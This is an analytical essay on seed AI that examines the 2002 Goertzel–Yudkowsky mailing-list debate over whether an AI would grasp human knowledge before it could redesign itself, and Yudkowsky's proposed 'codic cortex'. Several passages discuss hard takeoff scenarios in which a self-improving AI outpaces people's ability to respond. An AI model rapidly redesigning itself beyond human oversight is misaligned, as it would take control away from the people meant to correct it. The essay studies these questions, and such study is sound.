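# Seed AI: whether a machine will understand human knowledge before it can rewrite itself

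## What a seed AI is, and the two abilities whose order is disputed

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve its own workings, so that it does much of the remaining work on itself after its builders supply a starting program. The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2002 was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its entry describes a general-purpose AI that starts with minimal intelligence and recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention, reaching human-level reasoning or more over many iterations. A version of the entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work, lists abilities that earlier learning programs lacked, including understanding and rewriting one's own source code. The disagreement begins with a question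 the definition leaves open, which is whether such a program would also have to read books or follow a conversation.

Yudkowsky himself thought self-rewriting was the smaller part of the job. In *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) described seed AI as the sum of general AI, self-improving AI and Friendly AI (his term for AI that is safe and beneficial to people). He guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort and the other two 10 per cent each. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", and expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work in the early stages.

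Recursive self-improvement is improvement in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next one. A chess program that gets better at chess by playing improves itself, but the improvement is recursive only if playing also makes the program better at improving. Recent definitions vary in strictness. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires an AI system to take part in modifying itself, keep the changes, and use the revised version in later work, including later improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is stricter, requiring that a retained change alter how the next improvement comes about. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly requires changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. A program that fixes one slow routine and otherwise runs as before could meet the first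 definition but not the other two. The stricter definitions are worth keeping because the argument that made the idea famous depends on them.

That argument is older than the term. The British mathematician I. J. Good published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the passage in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He also reports a premise that arguments of this type need, the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis": increases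 in intelligence must bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. J. Storrs Hall had a related reservation. Even if people can build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can build another equal to itself, it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit. Good's machine already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, so it has every relevant ability at once. The order in which a machine gains these abilities is in question only if it starts below human level, as a seed AI does.

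The explosion might be quick or slow. A takeoff is the climb from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* calls it hard if it lasts minutes, days or months and soft if it lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the Alignment Forum summarises him, has three bands: fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A six-month takeoff is therefore hard on the first scale but moderate on the second. Bostrom's bands largely reflect whether governments and other institutions would have time to react, which matters more than the exact cut-offs. So it seems best to call a takeoff hard if it is too fast for people to respond to, and soft otherwise. Some critics would drop clock time and compare a takeoff with the work needed to align the systems, or make them pursue what people intend. That is probably a better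 measure, but it is harder to apply.

### Three abilities

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher then building a system called Novamente, disagreed with Yudkowsky in June 2002 about what a seed AI would master first. People in such disputes can easily confuse three abilities that need separate names.

Comprehension of human knowledge is the ability to learn usable facts, methods and skills from what people write, say and demonstrate. A student has this ability if she can read a textbook chapter on bookkeeping and then keep a shop's accounts. A program that only stores the chapter and prints it on request has not comprehended it. Text is not the only source of this knowledge. Goertzel (2002), in *RE: Seed AI*, expected the AI to pick up many thought-patterns implicitly, through interaction in shared environments, much as an apprentice learns a trade without anyone spelling it out.

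Code understanding is the ability to read, write and correct programs. A programmer uses it to work out why an online shop charges sales tax twice and to delete the duplicated line. This improves the shop's program without making the programmer more intelligent. Fixing the bug wouldn't make an AI more intelligent either, even if the faulty program were part of the AI's own code.

Self-redesign means changing one's own workings to become much more intelligent. As a hypothetical example, a woman who needs twenty repetitions to learn a foreign word might invent a learning procedure that needs only three, and then rebuild her memory to use it. People have done the first step, in the sense that they have invented many learning algorithms, but they have had to install them in machines rather than in themselves.

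An AI could be an excellent debugger and still be far from able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky laid out the stages of programming skill in between in *Levels of Organization*. At the lowest stage, an AI transforms code without changing the underlying algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does to make a program run faster. At the next, it understands what the code is for, so it can see what two different implementations of the same data structure have in common. Later, it can connect some measure of its own thinking, such as how fast a concept comes to mind, with a specific algorithm, which allows it to invent and test new ones. Only at the last stage does it have a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system, and the ability to fit a new process into that whole. Even then, Yudkowsky cautioned, an AI that can invent an algorithm need not invent a better one than its programmers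 have. The gap between understanding code and self-redesign has a further cause in present-day language models, because most of what a model knows lies in learned numbers called weights and not in the short program that runs them.

### Goertzel's three grades, and weak and strong self-improvement

In February 2002, four months before the June argument, Goertzel sorted self-modification into three grades, using the brain as his model. He admitted that the categories were crude. In the mildest grade, the low-level machinery stays fixed, as it does in the human brain, while high-level ways of learning and representing knowledge change with experience. Someone who learns to take good notes modifies herself in this way. In the middle grade, the system adjusts the machinery. Goertzel imagined an "uber-brain" that could insert new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct. In the most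 radical grade, the brain rebuilds itself at the molecular level, replacing its neurons and synapses with entirely different structures.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, quoted the grades in full and matched them to his own distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Changing habits while the machinery stays fixed corresponded to weak self-improvement, and adjusting or replacing the machinery to strong. Both kinds involve an improver and a store of content. In weak self-improvement, an improver of roughly constant power works on a store whose items reinforce one another. His main example is human culture, which has grown roughly exponentially because each piece of knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, while the brains that do the work have stayed essentially the same. He described human evolution similarly, with natural selection as the constant improver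 and genes as the store. In strong self-improvement, gains in the content directly increase the improver's intelligence.

Culture took off because an already powerful improver was working on it, whereas a seed AI begins with a very weak one. Yudkowsky concluded from this that the analogy with culture doesn't guarantee that a seed AI's growth would be even exponential in its early stages, or that it would stay merely exponential later on.

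The two schemes do not quite match, however. Goertzel's mildest grade explicitly lets high-level learning algorithms change. A person who learns to run controlled experiments, for example, gains knowledge and also becomes better at finding things out. Yudkowsky can count this as weak self-improvement only if the improver is the brain's hardware and everything learned is content. If methods of inquiry also belong to the improver, much of the history of science begins to look like strong self-improvement.

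Christian Szegedy (2002), another subscriber to the list, objected to the grades on different grounds the same day, also in *Re: Seed AI milestones*. He pointed out that almost any reasonably complex system is a universal computer, able in principle to compute whatever another can, so the three grades could differ only in efficiency. To establish such a difference, one would have to select tasks, choose a measure, and prove lower bounds on running time, which he thought almost impossible for most systems. He seems right about the difficulty of proof, but his objection weakens the grades less as a guide to takeoff, since how fast a system can improve depends in large part on its efficiency.

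A month later, in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, Goertzel (2002) came close to conceding that the boundary is a matter of degree. He compared a person who learns a new way of thinking with one who has a brain chip and can multiply a ten-digit number by a nine-digit one in a tenth of a second, and found that the difference was mainly one of extent. He also described a computer system as a stack of layers: hardware, operating system, programming language, AI program, and, at the top, the easily changed parts of that program. Intelligent changes lower in the stack tend to cause more change above them. He argued that a finite system that never alters its basic components will eventually reach a ceiling.

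### Yampolskiy's taxonomy, and improvement spread over many systems

Goertzel's grades measure how deep a change goes, while Yampolskiy sorts self-improving software by what the change achieves, and the two classifications do not match. Modification changes code without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection but does the same thing as before. Improvement, which he also calls weak self-improvement, makes a program better at its task but leaves the basic algorithm much as it was, and its returns diminish quickly. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimizes other programs for speed and is then applied to its own source code. The first pass might bring a gain of 20 per cent, the second 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Recursive improvement, his strong kind, can replace the original algorithm with a completely different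 one several times, with each version better than the last at producing the next. Engineering a faster type of memory would count towards it, but buying more memory would not.

The virus and the self-applied optimizer both rewrite their own code, which humans cannot do to their own neurons, but neither becomes increasingly able to improve itself. Access to one's own code is therefore a much weaker ability than self-redesign. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use his three levels in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They place virtually all current language models and agents at the middle level and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top.

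That judgment concerns single systems, but recursive improvement need not happen inside one. Yampolskiy had already allowed for an indirect form, in which people and AI programs together build better AI, although he was reluctant to call this self-improvement while the scientists themselves stayed the same. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the indirect form more weight. They say the process can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, provided that each cycle's output adds to the capacity for the next. They read Good in the same way, which seems fair, since his machine designs other machines. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise observe that when AI systems do AI research, improvement compounds across systems and not within one.

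The wider definition is more realistic, but it makes claims easier to overstate. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three claims: that AI helps with research, that better AI helps more, and that the research has become autonomous enough to sustain its own improvement. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. The definition of self-redesign should be widened too, so that a model that designs a much more intelligent successor counts as having the ability, even if its own workings never change.

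The question about seed AI has two parts. One is which ability comes first. Goertzel held that a machine would understand human knowledge well before it could redesign itself, and Yudkowsky held that it would understand code well before it understood human language. Both would be right if a machine learned to program, then to read, and only later to redesign itself. The other part is how the order affects the speed of a takeoff. A machine that has absorbed what people know but cannot yet redesign itself might give them time to respond, or that knowledge might only make the redesign go faster once it starts.

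## The 2002 exchange between Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about whether a machine would understand human knowledge before it could rewrite itself on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a mailing list for people who took far-future technology seriously. An early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky started the list because he thought most people could not think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they knew. It split off from an older list, the Extropians, and its main subject was AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with something like the breadth of human intelligence). The first message was sent on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, although LessWrong's *history of less wrong* puts the list's creation around 2001. In *SL4 chat on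 Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics. That may be why neither man asks whether a seed AI is possible in principle.

Yudkowsky was in his early twenties in 2002. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), in *Wired*, had described him as a 21-year-old researcher planning for computers far smarter than people. Goertzel had a doctorate in mathematics and had taught mathematics, computer science and psychology at several universities before going into business. His AI company Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, and a week later he wrote about the bankruptcy in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001). By 2002 he was building another AI system, Novamente, so he argued from that work, while Yudkowsky argued mostly from a written design.

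Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization* for a volume that Goertzel was co-editing, and Goertzel later became Director of Research at Yudkowsky's institute, according to *Ben Goertzel*, a speaker's biography from Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU). But they spent the spring of 2002 disagreeing about the paper. Goertzel mentioned that he and a colleague, Pei Wang, had once resolved about 75 per cent of their differences by finding a common language, and had attributed the other 25 per cent to intuition. Yudkowsky replied on 4 May that a common language might remove only 25 per cent of his differences with Goertzel, or even just 15, because he thought Goertzel was "doing everything wrong".

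The June 2002 thread was titled "How hard a Singularity?". On SL4, the Singularity meant whatever follows the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. A week earlier, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), Yudkowsky had complained that the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word for something less drastic. Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but expected technology to keep advancing along the same curves. Yudkowsky recalled that when Kurzweil was asked why AIs thinking a million times faster than people wouldn't speed things up, he answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, to stay on course. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both thought the pace could change, and they discussed how abruptly it would.

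On most points, Goertzel's message of 23 June contains his earlier claim, Yudkowsky's objection and Goertzel's new reply. Email programs add a mark to the front of a line each time it is quoted, so Goertzel's earlier words have two marks, Yudkowsky's answers have one, and Goertzel's new replies have none.

### Goertzel's case for human knowledge first

Goertzel thought an AI would understand human knowledge "well before" it could drastically modify its own source code to become vastly more intelligent, because he considered "intelligent goal-directed code self-modification" a very hard problem, harder than mastering human language.

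He supported this first with a point about inference. Conversation draws on a great breadth of knowledge and experience, he argued, but the thinking involved is mostly simple, whereas programming requires long chains of complex reasoning. His example was a sentence in which every man has a dog, and every girl likes to call that dog by a special pet name. In logical notation, with m for a man, d for a dog, g for a girl and n for a name, the sentence has the form

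∀m ∃d ∀g ∃n (g likes to call d by n)

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". Each choice depends on the ones before it, so the dog depends on the man, and the name depends on both the dog and the girl. If we swap the last two quantifiers, the sentence means that all the girls use the same name for a given dog. A programmer makes the same distinction when deciding whether to store one name for each dog or one for each pair of dog and girl. Goertzel observed that sentences like this are rare in English, but similar constructions are common in programs.

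The example supports Goertzel's argument less than it seems to. People find four nested dependencies hard because they can hold only so much in mind at once, and a machine need not have that limit. Goertzel conceded that AGIs might have an easier time than humans with complex logical constructions. He fell back on the claim that coding needs more advanced "schema/heuristics", by which he seems to have meant a feel for which approach to try when there are too many to try. This claim is more plausible, but the sentence about the dogs doesn't illustrate it.

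His second argument was that most people can't code, although nearly everyone can talk. This is true, but people have brains well suited to language and grow up surrounded by it. A pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers, which most people can't do in their heads. Goertzel needed a reason to think that whatever makes coding hard for people would also make it hard for machines. The only reason he offered was the complexity of the inferences, so the second argument adds little to the first.

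Goertzel could have made a better argument. In 2002 the world had many excellent programmers with access to written human knowledge, but none of them knew how to write a program with human-level intelligence. Programming skill and access to that knowledge were evidently not enough to design a mind. This supports Goertzel's view that self-redesign is very hard. It also shows that a mind can comprehend human knowledge without being able to redesign itself, since every human mind is like this. It does not show that a machine would have to acquire the abilities in that order.

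Goertzel's third argument was that people learn to program largely by example, by reading other people's code, gaining experience and working with experienced programmers. Without the reading and collaboration, he wrote, learning would be "a LOT slower", because each programmer would have to invent all the techniques alone. He made the same point about mathematics. Books rarely state which strategies tend to work for which kinds of theorem, and students learn this by reading proofs and asking questions about them. He thought someone who attacked a hard problem in number theory without any strategies drawn from earlier proofs would have a very low chance of success.

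I find this the most convincing of the three, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one he wanted. 

Other people's programs are human knowledge, and a machine could study them without knowing any English. Only the collaboration clearly needs conversation. Code written by others might therefore be the first human knowledge a machine absorbs, and learning to program and learning from people would then begin together. A machine that practises thousands of times faster than a student could also waste a lot of effort and still learn, so a "slower" method might still work.

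Goertzel required relatively little language ability of the machine. It had to communicate acceptably, understand language decently, and ask questions about unfamiliar subjects. It did not have to pass for a human speaker, because he thought it was harder to simulate another intelligence than to be oneself. He expected its conversation to seem alien until it was well past human-equivalent intelligence.

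### Yudkowsky's case for code first

Yudkowsky thought that, at every stage of its development, an AI would understand programs far better than what people say. He wrote that the AI "lives right next to source code", while human language is in another galaxy by comparison. Goertzel agreed that source code is closer to the AI, but replied that it is much more complicated.

An AI's closeness to its own code gives Yudkowsky's argument only limited support. People learn nothing about their neurons just by being close to them. A program can at least read its own code, but it may not understand what it reads. Yudkowsky intended to supply that understanding through a built-in sense for code, so his remark about where the AI lives is stronger as part of his design than as a claim about AI in general.

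He also argued that code is "vastly easier to experiment with than human language" and that the AI can accumulate experience faster. If a small program runs in a hundredth of a second, the AI could try more than eight million variations in a day, whereas a human partner who answered every ten seconds without sleeping would give it 8,640 replies. The AI can also easily see when the program fails, while a person may politely overlook a misunderstanding. For learning to program, this advantage seems very large.

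It shrinks when the AI experiments on its own intelligence. If a new learning method takes a day to show whether it learns better, the AI gets one result a day from each copy it can run, however fast the code executes. Yudkowsky had described a related difficulty in April, in *Patterns and intelligence* (2002), commenting that self-optimization is "not as easy as it looks". He imagined a codelet, a small piece of code that watches for certain complex conditions and prompts the AI to try a particular concept when they hold. The codelet contributes to intelligence only if running it repeatedly takes less computing than finding the concept some other way, and the conditions may hold on only a tiny fraction of occasions. Suppose each check takes 1 unit of computing, the conditions hold once in a thousand checks, and the AI could otherwise find the concept using 500 units. The codelet then uses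 1,000 units to save 500, so the AI is worse off with it, even though the codelet has no bug.

His next argument is that code has no outside references to the "black-box external world". To understand the word "umbrella" one has to know something about rain, but a routine that sorts a list is complete in itself. Many programs do depend on outside knowledge, however. The online shop's sales-tax code, for example, makes sense only to someone who knows what a tax is. Even when the AI works on its own code, which refers only to things inside the machine, it needs some standard for judging one version better than another. Emlyn O'Regan had raised this with Yudkowsky in July 1999. O'Regan understood Yudkowsky to have said that the AI's environment would be its own code, and objected that an AI can't optimize itself without a definition of "optimal", which he thought had to come from outside the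 code. The codelet partly supports his objection. The computing resources it uses are an internal matter, but how often it proves useful depends on the problems the AI will meet, which may come from anywhere.

Yudkowsky's remaining two arguments are about freedom from human conventions. In programming, the AI can find its own solution, since any procedure that sorts a list correctly will do, whereas a speaker who invents a new word for "umbrella" fails to communicate. The AI can also think in its own concepts when it programs, while language would make it handle "human-sized concepts" specialized for human senses that it may not have. The second argument is probably his best. An AI without eyes or a body could struggle to understand much of what people say to one another, and more speed would not supply the missing experience.

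Both points apply better to writing code than to reading it. Human programmers write a seed AI's first version, and to understand it the AI must work out what they meant, including the human-sized concepts they used to organize it. Goertzel's modest standard for language also weakens the point about senses. A machine could learn bookkeeping or number theory from people, asking about whatever it found unclear, without knowing what rain feels like.

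### Two claims that do not meet

Yudkowsky's prediction about code is compatible with Goertzel's prediction about self-redesign, though Yudkowsky evidently thought otherwise, since he called Goertzel's view "extremely odd".

The two predictions differ in form as well as in subject. Yudkowsky compares two levels of skill throughout the AI's development, and Goertzel compares the dates at which the AI passes two thresholds. If both skills were measured on a common scale from 0 to 100, learning from human books might require 40 in language, and redesigning one's own mind might require 90 in code. An AI at 60 in code and 40 in language would be ahead in code, as Yudkowsky predicted, and could also learn from books while still far from redesigning itself, as Goertzel predicted. These numbers are invented, and nobody on the list proposed such a scale. Without one, it isn't clear what it means for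 understanding of code to be "ahead" of understanding of language.

Each man also made his own order seem natural by comparing a modest version of the ability he expected first with a demanding version of the other. Goertzel, who expected language first, asked only for decent communication in language but for code changes that produce vastly greater intelligence. Yudkowsky, who expected code first, gave examples of what makes code easy that fit the writing and testing of ordinary programs, but he thought that learning language would require the AI to master concepts shaped by human senses.

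Goertzel also thought that source code was harder than language as such, and on this point he and Yudkowsky did disagree. But even if Yudkowsky was right, it would not follow that self-redesign comes early, unless an AI that understands code well is also close to being able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky's own account of the stages of programming skill, in *Levels of Organization*, places those two abilities far apart.

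Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI may have made the premise hard to notice. In November 1999 he had required a seed AI to understand its own source code and to be able to rewrite its own architecture. He expected the redesigns to continue until the AI reached the limits of its hardware or could design "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology. The definition is reasonable for a finished seed AI, which has all of these abilities, but it treats understanding and redesign as though they would arrive together in an AI still under development. On this question, at least, a common language might have removed more of the disagreement than the 25 per cent Yudkowsky allowed in May.

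### The consequence they agreed on

Goertzel concluded that if Yudkowsky's approach produced a seed AI before his own did, the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller. Yudkowsky agreed with a one-word reply, "Quite."

Neither of them says what the gap consists of, but the thread's title suggests time. On Goertzel's route, an AI reaches roughly human level by learning from people, and still has the hard problem of redesigning itself ahead of it. On Yudkowsky's, the AI's skill with code is always ahead of its other abilities, so by the time those reach human level it may be nearly ready to redesign itself, or already doing so. This fitted his earlier views. In May 2001 he had contrasted a fast path, on which AI passes a certain threshold and "flashes off to superintelligence", with a slow path, on which it reaches human equivalence and stays there for fifty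 years. He called the slow path "screamingly anthropomorphic". By April 2002 a subscriber to the Extropians list was attributing to Yudkowsky and others a scenario in which the AI writes all the necessary software itself in the last few minutes, without human guidance.

The agreed conclusion is weaker than it may sound. If an AI is far better at code than at conversation, it is unclear when it counts as human-level. Someone who waits for its weakest ability to catch up will start measuring late and find a short gap, even if the total time since the first working program is as long as on Goertzel's route. People who judged the AI by talking to it would have little warning, which matters a great deal, but this would be partly because of how they chose to measure it. The conclusion also assumes that skill with code leads fairly soon to self-redesign. If it doesn't, the AI could stay at human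 level for years as a superb programmer.

Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's approach was very unlikely to lead to a seed AI in the foreseeable future, so he did not regard the prospect as urgent. He added that he would be very happy to be wrong.

### Whether thought-patterns pass from teacher to machine

The two men also disagreed about what people could teach a machine. Yudkowsky had apparently given human teachers the job of supplying "domain problems at the right level". Goertzel expected that people would also teach the AI "a network of interrelated thought-patterns" by solving problems with it, much as they teach one another. He thought much of this would happen implicitly, without the teachers having to be able to state the patterns.

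Yudkowsky was not sure that people learn thought-patterns, "whatever those are", from each other. He asked Goertzel what kind of algorithm would absorb abstract thought-patterns from an AI's record of its interaction with a human. Yudkowsky predicted that "nothing will happen" if Goertzel didn't know in advance how this would work.

Goertzel replied that he had a fairly detailed understanding of how it could work. He said it was a kind of procedure learning in which the procedures were ways of thinking rather than physical actions, and that Novamente would handle it with its generic "schema learning" mechanisms, given "appropriate parameter settings". His examples of proofs and programming are good evidence that people absorb methods nobody has spelled out for them, and Yudkowsky's doubt on that point looks excessive. But the examples don't answer his question about how Novamente would extract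 those methods. A student who reads a hundred proofs already has a brain that can extract strategies from them, and "appropriate parameter settings" leaves most of how Novamente would do so unexplained.

Here, too, they were partly talking about different people. Goertzel had said that the teachers need not understand the transfer, and Yudkowsky insisted that somebody must, which in practice means the builders. A parent can teach a child to argue without a theory of learning because the parent did not have to build the child's mind.

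Yudkowsky's prediction rested on a distinction he had drawn in *Patterns and intelligence* between generic and general methods. A generic method, such as a neural network or simulated evolution, can be applied to any problem but usually solves only a small fraction of cases. A general method greatly reduces the computation needed to solve a wide range of problems. He gave the example of Garry Kasparov, who by his figures roughly matched the chess computer Deep Blue while considering 1.8 moves a second to its 2 billion. (The figure for Deep Blue is probably about ten times too high, but correcting it does not change the argument.) Kasparov's knowledge of chess was far more complex than Deep Blue's program, and it made the game far more tractable. Goertzel had defined a pattern as a representation of something by something simpler, so he was more willing to credit simple, widely applicable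 methods with a kind of general intelligence, though he agreed that they used too many resources.

Yudkowsky's prediction is too strong if taken literally, because evolution produced creatures that learn from one another without anyone knowing in advance how they would do it. Yudkowsky answered that evolution makes up for its weakness with an "unreasonable amount of computational power". So he was in effect predicting that a generic learner, on the computers its builders could afford, would learn nothing useful from watching people think, while Goertzel expected that the right settings would be enough for it to do so.

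They had already had much the same argument in May, about what an AI could learn from the internet. Goertzel wanted it to begin with financial and biological databases, then talk to biologists in a formal language, and only then read texts closely tied to the data it knew, such as financial news and descriptions of genes, so even his plan did not start with human language. Yudkowsky thought trading shares and analysing genes were utterly separate environments that happened to be reachable over the same network, with different regularities and different things a learner could do in them. He thought an AI would need specialized, built-in complexity for a domain before it could learn from experience there.

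## Yudkowsky's design for an AI with a built-in sense for code

Yudkowsky already had a proposal for what that built-in complexity might be for computer programs. He called it a codic cortex, or codic modality, by analogy with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes vision. An AI with one would perceive the structure of a program much as people perceive the shape of a chair. The idea grew out of his posts to the Extropians list in 1999 and 2000. He developed it most fully in *Levels of Organization*, written in 2002 and printed in 2007.

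### An AI that studies only itself

In July 1999, Yudkowsky answered O'Regan's complaint that it seems circular to optimize code to get better at optimizing code. He said the AI would never face the task in that form. It would consist of many modules, including ones for causal analysis, for combining elements into designs and for code. Any optimization task would break down into subproblems spread across these modules, and the AI could measure how well each module did its share. If the causal-analysis module often misidentified the line that caused a crash, for example, the AI would have a specific fault to work on. He thought these subproblems were varied enough that the AI wouldn't need other environments to learn from. Those environments would still be a useful source of analogies, just as a hacker benefits from learning programming languages she will never use.

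His evidence was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat whose rules of thumb could modify one another. Applying "Examine nearby cases" to "Investigate extreme cases" gives "Investigate cases close to extremes", a new and usable rule. But Yudkowsky also explained that Eurisko avoided sterility because it was improving its rules for many other problems at the same time. This counts against his claim, since an AI that worked only on itself would have no such problems to try its rules on.

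The following May, another subscriber, Hal Finney, doubted that a coding cortex could do more than parse and tidy code locally, which existing software already did. He argued that anything further required a deep understanding of what the code was for, which an "unintelligent brain fragment" would lack. Dan Fabulich answered that the fragment could do part of the work if the rest of the brain gave it something to do. He quoted Yudkowsky's observation that human intelligence comes from more than a hundred distinct brain areas, whose individual tasks are quite unlike intelligence as a whole. An AI could therefore improve one module at a time against a clear standard, and the gains would eventually add up.

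Improving individual modules may not improve the AI as a whole. A memory module that recalls ten times as many associations is better at its own task, but the AI may think less well if it has to sort through them all.

### Seeing code before writing it

Finney had also asked what the faculty would do. Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, replied that it "doesn't write code. It sees code." It would pick out low-level features first, then mid-level and high-level ones. One of his low-level examples is a missing check for null pointers. A pointer stores the address of something else in memory, but a null pointer leads nowhere, and a program that follows one will usually crash. The codic cortex would register the missing check as the eye registers an edge. At higher levels it would register structures such as recursion or a search tree, and at the top perhaps "modularity" or "elegance".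 None of these would be a goal, just as a person sees that a knife is sharp before thinking of cutting with it.

He suggested that such a faculty could simulate each line of code on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a statistical picture of what the line does.

A human reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe goes through it line by line and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, she loses track and reasons about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. Yudkowsky's AI would see all the code and all its features at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would then form the concept of tic-tac-toe and match it to the code. Only then could it imagine new code that fits the concept.

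This definition excludes optimizing compilers and also Deep Blue, which evaluated chess positions one at a time and, as Yudkowsky understood it, never detected patterns that recurred across them. He wrote that a sense is useless by itself and works as part of a larger mind that forms concepts from what it perceives. This largely answers Finney, because the rest of the mind would supply an understanding of purpose.

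According to Yudkowsky, Kasparov had an ordinary visual cortex, not a chess cortex, and had formed extremely powerful concepts about what he saw on the board. This example is awkward for Yudkowsky's proposal, because if someone can become world champion without a dedicated sense for chess, a mind might become an excellent programmer without one for code, by learning good concepts through whatever senses it has.

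### What two versions of a program have in common

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky placed the sense for code in a mind with five layers: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Programmers write the modalities, while the AI learns its concepts from experience. Similarly, people are born with circuits for detecting edges but have to learn about butterflies. He suggested three senses that might suit a primitive AI, in order of increasing difficulty: a sense for billiard balls, for a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and for a simple programming language. In each case the AI would receive its data in essentially the form the computer stores it. Most of the complexity of human vision goes into reconstructing solid objects from the light that reaches the eye. Code needs no such reconstruction, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's remark that the AI lives right next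 to it.

Yudkowsky took his account of what a sense should detect from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on colour. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies in roughly five to seven dimensions, so an eye would need more than the three colour channels people have to tell all surfaces apart. Natural light varies in only three dimensions: light to dark, yellow to blue, and red to green. Three channels are exactly enough to correct for changes in the light, so that a plum looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky inferred that senses exist to detect what stays constant. A sense for code should therefore perceive two versions of an algorithm as one thing in two "orientations", just as people see a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn.

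Yudkowsky's example of a stack shows what this would involve. A stack stores items so that the last one in is the first one out, like a pile of plates. Programmers call adding an item a "push" and removing one a "pop". One version uses an array, which is a row of numbered slots, and a count of the items. The other uses a linked list, in which each cell holds an item and the address of the cell below, and the program keeps only the address of the top cell.

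| Step | Array | Linked list | Item returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 5 | Slot 0 holds 5; count is 1 | Cell A holds 5, with nothing below; top is A | None |
| Push 8 | Slot 1 holds 8; count is 2 | Cell B holds 8 and the address of A; top is B | None |
| Pop | Count falls to 1 | Top becomes A | 8 |
| Pop | Count falls to 0 | Top becomes empty | 5 |

The two versions have almost nothing in common at the lowest level, since one does arithmetic on a counter and the other copies addresses. But both obey the same rule for any stack s and any item x:

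pop(push(s, x)) = (s, x)

If we push an item onto a stack and then pop the stack, we get the item back and the stack is as it was. The AI would have to perceive this rule through both sets of instructions. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought this was beyond any existing AI, at least if the AI had to figure it out on its own.

But the rule holds only while the array has room. If the array has 100 slots, the 101st push fails, whereas the linked list can keep growing until the computer runs out of memory. A thousand random tests with short sequences would not reveal this difference. Whether the two versions are equivalent depends on how many items the program will need to store, which can't be determined from the code of either one.

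Yudkowsky knew that code is unforgiving in this way. He called most human-written programs "crystalline" because a small change usually makes them crash, while a similar disturbance in a brain usually does only slight damage. For this reason, he thought a sense for code would be very challenging to design. There is also a theoretical obstacle, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. His answer to such difficulties was that no sense needs to handle every possible input. Beyond the first layer of the retina, human vision works only on the kinds of images that occur in the real world, and he thought that a sense which analysed all possible code equally well would probably be a design error. That seems right, but it does not help with the 101st push, because ordinary programs are full of such mistakes.

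### Programmers as blind painters

Yudkowsky expected a great deal from this sense because he thought people were bad at programming. Our ancestors never had to program, so evolution gave us no faculty for it. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to paint one pixel at a time, and he blamed this missing faculty for the fragility of our programs. An AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming well before it matched their general intelligence.

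He was less definite about when an AI could have this sense. He listed it among the senses that might suit a primitive AI, but he also wrote that it was "not likely to be attainable in the early stages". Both statements can be true if he meant a simple teaching language in the first and the AI's real source code in the second. In that case, a young AI might be good at toy programs but have little more sense for its own code than its programmers have.

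The speaker in Self-Aware Systems' *Self-Improving AI and the Future of Computing* (2007), a talk at Stanford, shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of human programmers and concluded that people should not write software at all. One of his reasons was that requirements keep changing, and a tiny change can mean rebuilding the whole program. But an AI that perceived code more clearly would still have to learn the requirements from whoever wants the program. The speaker proposed that machines should generate the code, and the first thing he said they would need was a precisely specified problem, but somebody still has to work out that specification.

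### The epochs

In Part III of the paper, Yudkowsky divided the development of a seed AI into "epochs", with separate sequences for code understanding, self-improvement, who drives progress, and overall intelligence. The sequence for code understanding has four epochs, and recognizing what the two stacks have in common belongs only to the second.

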